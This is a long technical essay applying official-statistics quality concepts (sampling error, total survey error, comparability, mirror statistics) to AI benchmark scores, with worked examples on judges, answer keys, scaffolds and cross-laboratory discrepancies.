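The method's other results may be as useful as the narrower intervals. On GPQA Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. The method also shows where random error comes from. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. One task involves answering questions about small tables of data, and the other involves judging whether an argument is logically valid. Compared with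 the logic task, results on the tables task varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. An evaluator should probably spend any extra money on more questions for the tables task and more runs for the logic task.

The idea of generalized accuracy still has a problem. A statistical office often draws its sample from an actual list of households or firms, but Miller's population of questions is hypothetical and infinite, and benchmark developers rarely sample from anything like it. Bean and colleagues found that many used whatever data were at hand. The standard error is then calculated as if the questions had been drawn at random, even though they were not. It is still a useful minimum, because a score is at least as uncertain in practice as it would be under ideal sampling.

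### Related items and paired models

The formula for the standard error also assumes that the items are independent, but in many tests they come in related groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions about it wrong. If the results within each passage agreed perfectly, the test would contain only 588 independent observations. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds a term for the correlation between results in the same group. Using results from Anthropic's models, he found that it raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into many languages.

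Groups of related items are not always so easy to see. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They found that items remained related even after allowing for the abilities the benchmarks were meant to measure. Standard errors that treat such items as independent are likely to be too small.

Most readers want to compare models, and the relation between the models' results on the same items helps with this. Suppose two models answer the same 500 items. Both solve the same 290 and miss the same 105. Only the first model solves another 60, and only the second solves the remaining 45. The scores are 70% and 67%, a gap of 3 points.

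The two models were scored on the same items, so if the items happened to be easy, they were easy for both. A paired analysis accounts for this by using the difference on each item, which is +1 for 60 items, −1 for 45 and 0 for the other 395. These differences have a mean of 0.03 and a variance of 0.21 − 0.03², or about 0.209, so the standard error of the gap between the scores is √(0.209/500), or about 2.0 points. Treating the scores as independent would mean adding their variances. Their standard errors are 2.05 and 2.10 points, which would give the gap a standard error of √(2.05² + 2.10²), or about 2.9 points.

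Pairing roughly halves the variance here without requiring more test items. The gap is still not statistically significant, because the 95% interval includes zero both with pairing (about −1 to +7 points) and without it (about −3 to +9). If the same pattern continued on a longer test, a 3-point gap would become significant at about 900 items with pairing and 1,840 without. A launch announcement that ranked the first model above the second would rest on a difference that chance could well have produced.

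The advantage depends on the same items being hard for both models. Miller thinks this is likely even for unrelated models, and recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the models' item scores. Calculating these requires both models' item results, so an outsider who has only the two percentages must use the wider interval. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position* that item-level results should be published because evaluators need them to diagnose faulty benchmarks. Allowing paired comparisons is another reason to publish them.

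### Errors from prompts and judges

Sampling is only one source of error in a survey. From the 1940s, survey statisticians developed the total survey error framework, which covers everything that separates an estimate from the truth. *Bit by Bit* divides the sources of error into representation (whom the survey reaches) and measurement (what researchers learn from their answers). A survey that handles one perfectly still gives bad estimates if it handles the other badly.

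Of the seven standard indicators that Eurostat lists under accuracy and reliability for quality reports, only one concerns sampling error. Others count units that should not have been in the survey, people who did not respond, questions left unanswered and values that the statistical office filled in itself. Some have counterparts in benchmarks, such as the share of items that a model refused to answer or that failed for technical reasons.

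In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) adapts the framework to AI and calls it Total Evaluation Error. The evaluator runs a pilot experiment that combines every item with several prompt wordings, temperatures and judges (models that grade the answers). A statistical model then divides the variance into components for each of these four factors, for interactions between them, and for differences between identical runs. An item-by-judge interaction, for example, means that judges disagree about particular items.

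A follow-up calculation, known as a decision study, uses the components to predict the standard error of designs that nobody has run yet. With *V* prompt wordings and *J* judges, the variance of a score on a very long test approaches

σ²(prompt)/*V* + σ²(judge)/*J*

This expression doesn't include the number of items, so an evaluator who uses one prompt and one judge can't reduce these two errors by adding items.

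Messing applied the method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. He gave 36 prompts to four models and, after excluding three refusals, had 141 prompt-response pairs to classify as safe or unsafe. Three judges graded each pair eight times under every combination of five wordings of the instructions and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 gradings at a cost of about $12. In the November 2026 version of the paper, differences between judges account for 43.8% of the variance, the item-by-judge interaction for another 16.7%, and the wording of the instructions for less than 0.5%.

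The first version, from April 2026, attributed 43.9% to the item-by-judge interaction. The two figures are similar but lead to different advice. Judges' disagreements about particular items partly cancel over a longer test, so the April version recommended doubling the items as the most effective change. But a longer test doesn't reduce the error from one judge being consistently stricter than another, so the November version ranks adding judges first and adding items second.

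Averaging over more judges would reduce the standard error, with most of the benefit coming from the first few. If the variance of a score from one judge divided up in the November proportions, the two judge components would make up 60.5% of it. Averaging over three judges would divide those components by three, reducing the total variance by about 40% and the standard error by about 23%. Ten judges would reduce the standard error by about 33%.

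These percentages should not be carried over to other benchmarks. With only three judges, the estimate of how much judges differ is very uncertain. The share for prompts also depends heavily on which prompts the evaluator tries. In an analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Messing excluded a prompt that failed to ask for a letter, because many of the answers were cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the variance to 70%. Messing recommends a pilot study for each new application. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for the work, although the results reflect poorly on benchmarks that use a single judge.

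Ignoring these components does more harm as the test gets larger. Messing simulated confidence intervals for results from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, but used AI judges in place of the voters. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed the interval around one judge's opinion.

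Agent benchmarks have a similar problem. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on 89 command-line tasks, and the intervals on its leaderboard reflect only the variation between repeated runs of those tasks. In NIST's terms they describe benchmark accuracy, though readers probably take them to describe the models in general. The published intervals did not overlap for 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and of scaffold, the intervals overlapped for all 16.

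Random error also turns into bias when a developer tries several configurations and publishes the best. The best of ten equally good configurations will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Before launching Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the top scorer, according to research that Messing cites. He estimates that, at the typical number of votes for a newly launched model, a developer could gain 10 points on the Arena's rating scale from 27 attempts. The gain would be 41 points if one AI judge with one prompt replaced the human voters, and 7 points with three AI judges and five prompts.

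Total Evaluation Error measures reliability, meaning whether repeated measurements give the same answer. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but wrong. Messing acknowledges that the method cannot show whether the items cover the intended subject, so a toxicity benchmark without coded hate speech would give precise but incomplete results. The method also leaves out interactions between the judge and the model under test, so it will not show whether a judge favours the style of one developer's models.

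### Wrong answer keys and faulty graders

Weak elicitation and contamination can both bias a score, usually in opposite directions. A further source of bias is the marking itself. Suppose a share *w* of the answer keys is wrong. Let *p* be the model's true success rate and *q* the chance that its answer happens to match a wrong key. The expected score is

(1 − *w*)*p* + *wq*

and the bias is −*w*(*p* − *q*). With 4% of keys wrong and a 5% chance of matching a wrong key, a model that truly solves 90% of the items can expect 86.6%. The bias of −3.4 points is more than twice the standard error on a 500-item test. A model that solves 60% loses only 2.2 points, so wrong keys penalise the better model more and shrink the gap between them. They can even reverse a ranking if one model has learned the faulty answers from leaked test material, since it earns marks for repeating them.

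Error rates can be far higher than 4%. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43%. Epoch AI's rescaling divides the scores by 0.57, the share of sound items. This removes the bias but increases the variance, so a standard error of 3 points becomes more than 5. The correction works only if the error rate is right and models score zero on the faulty items. Repairing or removing those items is better where the evaluator can identify them.

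Graders reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. If a grader accepts a share *a* of correct answers and a share *b* of wrong ones, a model whose true rate of correct answers is *p* has an expected score of *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*). With *a* at 95% and *b* at 10%, a model with a true rate of 90% scores 86.5%, while one with a true rate of 30% scores 35.5%. At a true rate of about 67% the errors cancel, so an evaluator who validated the grader only on a model near that rate could wrongly conclude that it was unbiased.

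Averaging over several judges helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. On 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, Messing found that a single judge rating answers on a five-point scale agreed with the human vote 67.0% of the time, while an average over judges and prompts agreed 72.5% of the time. Some of the remaining disagreement arises because people also differ about which answer is better. Averaging does not remove mistakes that the judges share. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, and an analysis of reliability does not detect it.

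Finding bias therefore requires comparing the results with something outside the test, usually a careful check by people. Disagreement between judges can show where to start checking. In another of Messing's analyses, nine people and a set of AI judges classified 50 responses about political institutions. The AI judges tended to agree less with the human majority on items where the AI results varied more (a correlation of −0.68 between variance and agreement). NIST similarly suggests using estimated difficulty to identify questions that may be faulty.

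Such methods find errors efficiently but cannot give an error rate, because they check only the items likely to have errors. Checking the items that strong models fail has the same weakness, and it also misses wrong answer keys that the models happen to match. To estimate the rate, the evaluator needs a random sample of items. If experts check 100 of them and find 5 wrong keys, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a standard error of about 2 points. If the evaluator published this estimate next to the score, readers would know about an error that no confidence interval includes. Brackstone (2001), in *How Important Is Accuracy?*, noted the complaint that statistical offices' accuracy measures mislead because they cover only some aspects of accuracy. He drew the opposite conclusion and urged statisticians to keep working on the errors they could not yet measure.

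## Comparability: when two laboratories' scores can be set side by side

Suppose two laboratories test their models on the same benchmark and report 70% and 62%. The gap may come partly from errors, such as a grader that rejects correct answers, and partly from the laboratories' deliberate choices, such as how long a model could work on each task. As with the labour force surveys, Eurostat counts such errors under accuracy and such choices under comparability, and it judges comparability only from the design of the two processes.

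An analyst can assess the comparability of two figures from their methods alone. Eurostat recommends starting with the methods, because the figures may indicate the size of a problem but can't show its cause. Errors can make figures from identical methods differ, and figures from different methods can agree if the effects of those differences happen to cancel. In statistics for 1994, three sources put 42%, 48% and 26% of British adults aged 25 to 64 in the lowest band of education. Eurostat attributed discrepancies like this partly to classification difficulties, which a larger sample would not have fixed.

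Eurostat considers it worth asking whether different methods explain a gap between two results only if the gap is larger than the known errors could produce. This rule works only if someone has measured the errors. Suppose one survey has a non-response rate of 10% and another, with no money for follow-up, has a rate of 40%. Each office would probably report its rate under accuracy. But in a publication that shows both results, Eurostat would rather treat the difference in rates as a comparability problem, unless the offices have worked out how much bias each rate causes. AI evaluators face a similar problem when a request to a model fails for technical reasons. One laboratory may repeat the request until it succeeds, while another marks it as a wrong answer.

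### How methods differ between laboratories

Laboratories do not always use the same problems from a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 problems in which agents repair faults in real software. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of them because of trouble with its infrastructure. Leaving out 23 problems can change a score by only a few percentage points. A model that solved 334 of the 477, or 70%, would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on all 500, depending on the other 23.

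Prompts differ even more often. Epoch AI tried several prompt wordings and temperatures for GPQA Diamond with gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions the differences were not statistically significant. Epoch AI thinks the prompt now matters little for reasoning models on simple tests, though it can matter a great deal for agents.

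For agents, the scaffold is usually a bigger concern. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the scaffold changed the results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A model whose scaffold includes web search may find an answer that a model without it has to work out.

The number of attempts can matter just as much. If a model has a probability *p* of solving an item on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

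1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Two models that both average 40% on single attempts can score differently when allowed three attempts per item. A model with a 40% chance on every item would rise to 78%, while one with an 80% chance on half the items and no chance on the rest would rise only to about 50%. A reader who has only the three-attempt score cannot work out the single-attempt score without the results for each item.

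Reasoning budgets are harder for outsiders to see. Evaluators usually count them in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The larger version of gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA Diamond, and Epoch AI had to drop several hosting companies that set lower limits. Scores can also depend on the programming interface used to reach the model. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

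Sometimes the two scores come from different versions of the model. In 2025 Meta admitted promoting scores from a version that differed from the one it offered to developers, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports.

Graders also differ, and how much this matters probably depends on the kind of answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports what happened when a second AI judge regraded the stored answers of nine models on 22 tasks. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and no model's score changed by more than 0.22 points. Some of these tasks have definite answers, such as true or false, which leave little to disagree about. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) reports a much larger effect for models that hold conversations about images. Eleven models graded every conversation, and the choice of judge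 affected a score about as much as the choice of model being tested.

Comparisons between laboratories are especially at risk if each laboratory uses its own model as the judge. In the same experiment, all eleven models favoured their own conversations, by 2.6 points on average. The weakest model gained the most, 12.9 points. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests to agents, separates this favouritism from a judge's general strictness and from the real quality of its work:

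self-preference = (judge's score for itself − judge's score for others) − (peers' score for the judge − peers' score for others)

If a judge gives itself 7 and other models 5, while its peers give it 6.5 and the others 5.5, its self-preference is its own 2-point gap minus its peers' 1-point gap, or 1. In the K-Bench results, Grok 4.5 had a negligible self-preference of 0.11. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 0.83, about twice the gap between the top two models on the leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the strictest judge on the panel, so an evaluator who checked only for leniency would have missed its self-preference.

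### One model with two scores

Four companies announced new models in the same week of September 2026, and Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared their tables of results. Anthropic and Meta gave very different scores for the same models on two agent benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% | −7.1 |
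| AutomationBench | Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% | +23.4 |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% | +27.1 |

Marie suspects that the benchmark revision, harness, tools, budgets or scoring differed. On AutomationBench, both models scored far higher in Meta's table, so the cause is unlikely to be specific to one of them, such as an outdated version of Opus 5. A difference that affects every model, such as revised tasks or more generous scoring, is a better explanation. A generally stronger setup at Meta would not explain both benchmarks, because Meta's figure for OSWorld 2.0 is lower. The cause can't be narrowed down further, because Meta took its comparison scores from its own tests, official leaderboards and other developers' announcements, and the companies disclosed only part of their settings.

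Google's table also lists a score of 75.4% for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0. Google states that it copied this number from Anthropic's announcement, so it is not independent support for Anthropic's figure.

To find the cause of a gap between two scores, someone has to rerun the test and change one thing at a time. Epoch AI did this when it ran gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond through several hosting companies and kept everything else constant. Through one of them, Amazon Bedrock, the model performed the same at all three levels of reasoning effort because OpenRouter, the service that forwarded the requests, did not pass the effort setting on correctly. An evaluator who used this route could easily have published a score as "high effort" when the model had not run at that setting.

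Reproducing a known score on a simple test can help rule out such faults. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 on several agent benchmarks, with fixed token budgets and a standard scaffold. It also reproduced the developer's score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model correctly. If the agent scores then differ from the developer's, the scaffold and the token budget become more likely explanations.

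Eurostat calls two figures "reconcilable" if the gap between them can be divided among its causes, and ideally it would like offices to do this. Suppose a developer reports 62% for a model and an outside evaluator gets 50%. The evaluator reruns the test with the developer's scaffold and gets 58%, then also raises the token budget and gets 61%. The scaffold accounts for 8 points and the budget for 3, which leaves 1 point that could be chance. This division depends on the order of the changes, because the larger budget might have added very little with the evaluator's original scaffold.

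### What the public record allows

Most readers lack the information for this kind of work. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examines 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download. In eight, the developers reran the rival models under one setup. In 22, they copied at least some of the comparison scores from other reports. A gap between a copied score and a new one may come from differences in the models, the methods or both.

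In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) audited a much larger record in June 2026. They applied their proposed common format for reporting evaluations to published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks from 30 organisations. The total is 101,843 results in the abstract and 101,955 in the body and appendix, a difference of about 0.1%, and the main findings use other totals.

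The results came mainly from a community repository that collects the output of common harnesses and leaderboards. Software matched the names that organisations use for the same model or benchmark, then split the results into 50,461 entries, each for one model, one benchmark and one way of scoring. The researchers checked whether each entry included the temperature and maximum output length. For agent benchmarks, they also looked for the evaluation plan and its limits.

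They found that 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one of these fields. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%, and no agent entry had a plan or limits. The record held scores from both the developer and an outsider for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries contained none. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the wider documentation specified in the format.

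These figures describe only what is in the record, which may be less than the developers published. A temperature setting reported in a footnote counts as missing if nobody entered it in the repository. But the check is lenient. An entry could pass without including the prompt, and Reuel and colleagues point out that their list leaves out details such as the hardware.

The audit covered 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, and 98.2% of them had only one reporter, so readers cannot tell whether a second laboratory would get a different score. Benchmarks for agents had the largest share of results that came only from the developer, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. This is unfortunate because agent scores depend most on the scaffold.

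Reuel and colleagues grouped scores that several organisations had given the same model on the same benchmark, and flagged any group whose scores differed by more than 5% of the scale (5 points on a scale from 0 to 100). They flagged 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations.

The paper also states that only 7.2% of the about 900 pairs with more than one reporter showed a flagged gap. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, 6 of the 166 models with scores from at least two organisations had a flagged gap. The paper does not explain why the shares differ so much, so the 51.9% is best read as applying only to the 181 groups, not as the chance that any two reporters disagree.

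The threshold also isn't adjusted for chance variation. Suppose two laboratories each run the same model once on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, with identical methods. If the model's probability of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, as in Miller's example, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 4.1 points and would exceed 5 points more than a fifth of the time. On a test with thousands of questions, chance would almost never produce such a gap.

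Some flagged gaps may come from false matches. When the researchers checked samples of 200 names, the software had identified 98.3% of the models correctly but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. It may therefore have treated two different tests as one, although it may also have missed real matches. In one flagged case, one organisation reported a score of 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro and another reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models with 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may well have tested different models.

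### Mirror statistics

Statistical offices can sometimes check one country's figures against another's. For example, Belgium and the Netherlands both count the people who move from Belgium to the Netherlands, Belgium as departures and the Netherlands as arrivals. Eurostat calls such pairs mirror statistics. If Belgium's figure is 10% higher, Belgium may have counted too many people, the Netherlands may have counted too few, or the two may define migration differently.

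International trade is the classic case. One country's exports to another should equal the other's imports from it, but one record may include freight and insurance, and goods may leave in December and arrive in January. Offices can usually adjust for these differences in method, and what remains is a fairly good measure of the errors. Eurostat's standard indicator divides the gap between two records *a* and *b* by their average:

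asymmetry = (*a* − *b*) / ((*a* + *b*)/2)

If one country records exports of 105 and the other records imports of 95, the asymmetry is 10%. Offices can repeat this calculation over time to see whether agreement is improving. In the EU's current account, which covers trade and income flows between countries, mismatches fell from 3.6% of all recorded credits and debits in early 2008 to around 1% from 2010 onward.

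A developer's score and an outsider's score for the same model on the same benchmark are also two records of one quantity. Epoch AI has compared them for GPQA Diamond, using one leading model from each of eight developers:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
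| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences between the published scores and Epoch AI's was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically. The published score for Mistral Large came from another evaluator, with the company's endorsement. Of the seven scores that developers produced themselves, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across the seven was 1.1 points. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, at least six of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence that developers' scores run slightly high.

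Epoch AI's significance test may also have attributed too many gaps to chance. Its standard errors, between 2.0 and 3.2 points, are about the size expected from the choice of 198 questions alone. But Epoch AI and the developers used the same questions, so that choice cannot explain a gap between their scores. If the developers averaged many runs, some of the smaller gaps might have been significant in a test that excluded this source of error.

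GPT-5's asymmetry of only 1.4% shows that scores can agree closely on a simple multiple-choice test despite the different prompts. For Opus 5 on AutomationBench, the asymmetry between Meta's and Anthropic's figures is 61%. Near the top of the scale, the indicator can understate differences in failure rates. Scores of 98% and 96% have an asymmetry of about 2%, although the lower score implies twice as many failures. Evaluators should therefore also report the gap in points.

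A mirror comparison cannot show which score is right, and even matching scores may both be wrong, because both laboratories may have used the same wrong answer keys or one may have copied the other's number, as Google did. Both laboratories must also have run the same test. The developer of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, while CAISI measured it as significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on its own software benchmark. CAISI's result is a good reason to doubt the developer's claim, but it does not show that the developer's scores were wrong, because the tests were different.

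### Counting differences in design

Without a second score for the same model, an analyst can still compare the methods. Eurostat suggests a simple scheme for surveys in different countries. The analyst lists the design elements that could affect the result and marks each one 0 if the two surveys match and 1 if they differ. Each element also gets a weight that reflects how much it could matter. The result is the weighted share of elements that differ:

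*D* = Σ *wᵢdᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of element *i* and *dᵢ* is its mark. The table below applies the formula to two invented reports, in which laboratories A and B each publish their own model's score on the same coding benchmark. The weights are also invented, but they roughly follow the size of the effects described above.

| Element | Report A | Report B | Weight | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
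| Items | All 500 | 477 of 500 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt | The benchmark's own | The benchmark's own | 1 | 0 |
| Tools | Command line | Command line and web search | 2 | 1 |
| Scaffold | Public standard | In-house | 3 | 1 |
| Attempts | One per item | One per item | 3 | 0 |
| Reasoning budget | 500,000 tokens per task | Not stated | 3 | Unknown |
| Grader | The benchmark's automatic tests | The benchmark's automatic tests | 2 | 0 |
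| Model version | As released | As released | 3 | 0 |

The weights add up to 18, and the known differences add up to 6. If B used the same reasoning budget as A, *D* is 6/18, or 33%. If B used a different one, *D* is 9/18, or 50%. Eurostat's scheme has no mark for "unknown", but benchmark scores need one because settings are missing so often. Reporting the range of 33% to 50% also avoids rewarding B for leaving the budget out, as counting a missing budget as a match would.

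The count is useful mainly for deciding which comparisons to distrust and what to ask the laboratories. It cannot show how much of a gap comes from differences in method, or even which laboratory those differences favour. B's web search probably helped its model, but leaving out 23 items could have raised or lowered its score. The marks also do not reflect the size of a difference, so B would get the same mark for items if it had run only 50 of the 500.

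The weights are also a matter of judgement. Doubling the weight of the scaffold would move the range from 33–50% to 43–57%. A group of evaluators could agree on weights in advance, ideally based on experiments that change one element at a time, but a coding benchmark and a multiple-choice test would need different weights. Even a count of zero covers only the design. If B's harness had a bug that rejected correct answers, the scores would not be comparable in practice, even if the two reports matched on every line.

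## Why a better measurement can make a worse comparison

When differences in method make two laboratories' scores hard to compare, both can use the same harness, scaffold and budget. But a common setup may suit neither model, and both scores may then fall well short of what the models can do. If each laboratory tuned the setup to its own model, both scores could become more accurate while the difference between them became less accurate.

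### How statisticians state the conflict

Eurostat's 2009 handbook has a chapter on trade-offs between the dimensions of quality. It counts eight components, which form 28 pairs. Eurostat then sets aside accessibility and clarity, because improving them rarely harms anything else except by using up money. That leaves about 15 pairs, of which it discusses the six it considers most significant:

- Relevance and accuracy: if an office redesigns a sample to give regional figures without enlarging it, the national totals become less precise.
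- Relevance and timeliness: collecting more detail takes longer.
- Relevance and coherence: fine-tuning a definition for one group of users can make a statistic harder to combine with others.
- Relevance and comparability over time: a new definition or classification may break the series.
- Comparability between regions and comparability over time: when a country changes its method to match its neighbours, its new figures may no longer match its old ones.
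- Accuracy and timeliness: stopping data collection early makes a figure less accurate.

Accuracy against comparability is one of the 15 pairs but not one of the six, although the handbook contains a likely example. In 1983 Finland switched its labour force survey from postal questionnaires to personal interviews, which raised the estimate of employed people by 100,000. If the interviews gave the better count, the switch made the 1983 figure more accurate but the estimated change since 1982 less accurate, because that change included the effect of the new method.

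The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a US statistical agency, states this conflict more directly. In Standard 2-5-2 of *Maintaining Data Series Over Time*, it recognises that the wish for consistency can clash with the need to improve a data collection. Staff who want to change a key variable or a survey procedure have to justify the change by its usefulness to policy makers and analysts, and explain how they will preserve the analysis of trends.

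Later guidance is no more explicit. Eurostat's 2020 handbook has no chapter on trade-offs, and its guidelines on quality assurance only tell offices to refer to "trade-offs between quality aspects". *A Framework for Data Quality*, from the US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, is similarly general. It asks agencies to record which trade-offs or caveats each threat to quality warrants. *Methods changes and official statistics*, from Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, comes closer. It warns that a new method may improve one area and leave others less well measured. The regulator expects statisticians to publish their reasons, including what they decided not to do.

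Brackstone wanted survey designers to consider how each option for sampling and estimation would affect both accuracy and comparisons over time. Statisticians may think first of other conflicts, though. *Beyond code of practice*, an article about Statistics Norway's experience, names the trade-offs among accuracy, timeliness and cost effectiveness as those that come most readily to mind.

According to *Quality procedures for survey transitions*, statistical offices tend to leave surveys unchanged for as long as possible to avoid interrupting a series. The Scottish Government's *Guide to basic quality assurance in statistics* advises that figures used in government targets should normally stay on the old basis, and that ministers must agree if this is impossible. This makes sense when the main question is whether a figure has changed. A developer that has promised extra safeguards once a model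 scores above 50% on some test has a similar reason to keep the test unchanged, because a better scaffold could raise the score above 50% even if the model hasn't changed.

### The error in a gap

*Quality Concept for Official Statistics*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences, argues that biases do less harm to comparisons when they are similar in structure. It therefore recommends producing statistics with a common, "hopefully good", methodology, which should both reduce the biases and make them more alike.

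These are two separate benefits, and a short derivation shows how they can come apart. Let *t* be a model's true value, *b* the bias of its score and *e* the random error, so that model A's score is *t*ᴬ + *b*ᴬ + *e*ᴬ and model B's is *t*ᴮ + *b*ᴮ + *e*ᴮ. Subtracting the true gap from the measured gap leaves

error in the gap = (*b*ᴬ − *b*ᴮ) + (*e*ᴬ − *e*ᴮ)

The next step is to square this and average over repetitions of the test. The cross term disappears because the random errors average zero, and the result is

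mean square error of the gap = (*b*ᴬ − *b*ᴮ)² + varᴬ + varᴮ − 2cov

Here varᴬ and varᴮ are the variances of the two scores, and cov is their covariance. The covariance is positive when the random errors in the two scores tend to go in the same direction, as they usually do when both models answer the same items.

Each score has its own mean square error, *b*² + var. Expanding the squared bracket and collecting these terms gives

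mean square error of the gap = MSEᴬ + MSEᴮ − 2(*b*ᴬ*b*ᴮ + cov)

MSEᴬ and MSEᴮ measure the accuracy of each score separately. The last term measures how much error the two scores share, which cancels when a reader subtracts one from the other. An improvement that lowers MSEᴬ and MSEᴮ therefore makes the comparison worse if it shrinks the last term by more than the combined fall in MSEᴬ and MSEᴮ.

Suppose the scores of models A and B are both 10 points too low and there is no random error. The gap between them is then correct. If an engineer finds a better prompt for model A, and its score is now only 2 points too low, A's score is much more accurate and B's is unchanged. But the gap is now wrong by 8 points.

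The formula also shows that a shared method helps only if it makes the biases similar or the random errors more closely related. Using the same software for both models does not guarantee either effect.

### Three ways to test the same two models

Suppose model A can solve 80% of a kind of task and model B 74%, each with the best setup that fits within a given budget. The true gap is 6 points. The table shows three invented tests of these models, ignoring random error.

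| Setup | Score of A | Score of B | Average bias, ignoring sign | Measured gap | Error in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared harness that suits neither model | 70 | 65 | 9.5 | 5 | −1 |
| Each laboratory's own best setup | 79 | 69 | 3 | 10 | +4 |
| A shared harness that suits only A | 78 | 62 | 7 | 16 | +10 |

With the harness that suits neither model, both scores are poor estimates of what the models can do, but the gap between them is nearly right. When each laboratory uses its own setup, the scores become more accurate and the gap becomes less accurate. A's laboratory came within a point of the best possible result, while B's fell 5 points short, so part of the measured gap reflects the difference in the laboratories' skill at elicitation.

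The harness that suits only A produces the worst comparison, even though its scores are closer to the truth on average than those from the harness that suits neither model. Both laboratories use an identical method, so a count of design differences, like the one Eurostat suggests for surveys, would be zero. If the harness had suited B instead, with the biases swapped, the weaker model B would have scored 72 and A only 68.

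Random error affects the comparison less on a long test than on a short one. Suppose both models answer the same 500 items once and the random errors in their scores have a correlation of 0.5. The root mean square error of the gap is then about 2.3 points with the harness that suits neither model, 4.5 with the laboratories' own setups, and 10.2 with the harness that suits only A. With 50 items, the figures are about 6.7, 7.4 and 11.9. On the short test, the harness that suits neither model is only slightly better than the laboratories' own setups, because most of the error in both comparisons is random. The harness that suits only A still gives a clearly larger error.

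### What the true value refers to

The biases in these examples depend on what the score is meant to measure. The true values of 80 and 74 are the best each model can do within the budget. If the evaluator had instead wanted to measure how well the models work in the harness that suits neither of them, 70 and 65 would be unbiased and the true gap would be 5 points.

The Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences notes that the content of a survey variable often depends on how the statistical office measures and collects it, which is another reason to use a common methodology. An AI agent's scaffold also helps produce its result, so a score "with this scaffold" and a score "with the best available scaffold" can be two different quantities, either of which can be measured well or badly.

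A tax office that plans to run its chosen model in that same harness should use the scores of 70 and 65. For this buyer, the estimate of 79 is biased upward by 9 points. A regulator who wants to know what a skilled person could get from the models needs the estimates of 80 and 74. Part of the apparent conflict between accuracy and comparability is therefore a difference between users' needs, which Eurostat would discuss under relevance. This may be one reason why the trade-off between accuracy and comparability has no heading of its own.

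The conflict remains for the regulator, but the error it can cause is limited. When the true value is the best a model can do within a budget, weak elicitation can only lower the score. The biases in two models' scores are then both negative or zero, so the gap between the scores can't be wrong by more than the larger bias. If every laboratory gets within 2 points of its model's best performance, no gap is wrong by more than 2 points, apart from random error. Better elicitation can still make a comparison worse, as in the table, but the comparison becomes accurate once elicitation is good enough for every model.

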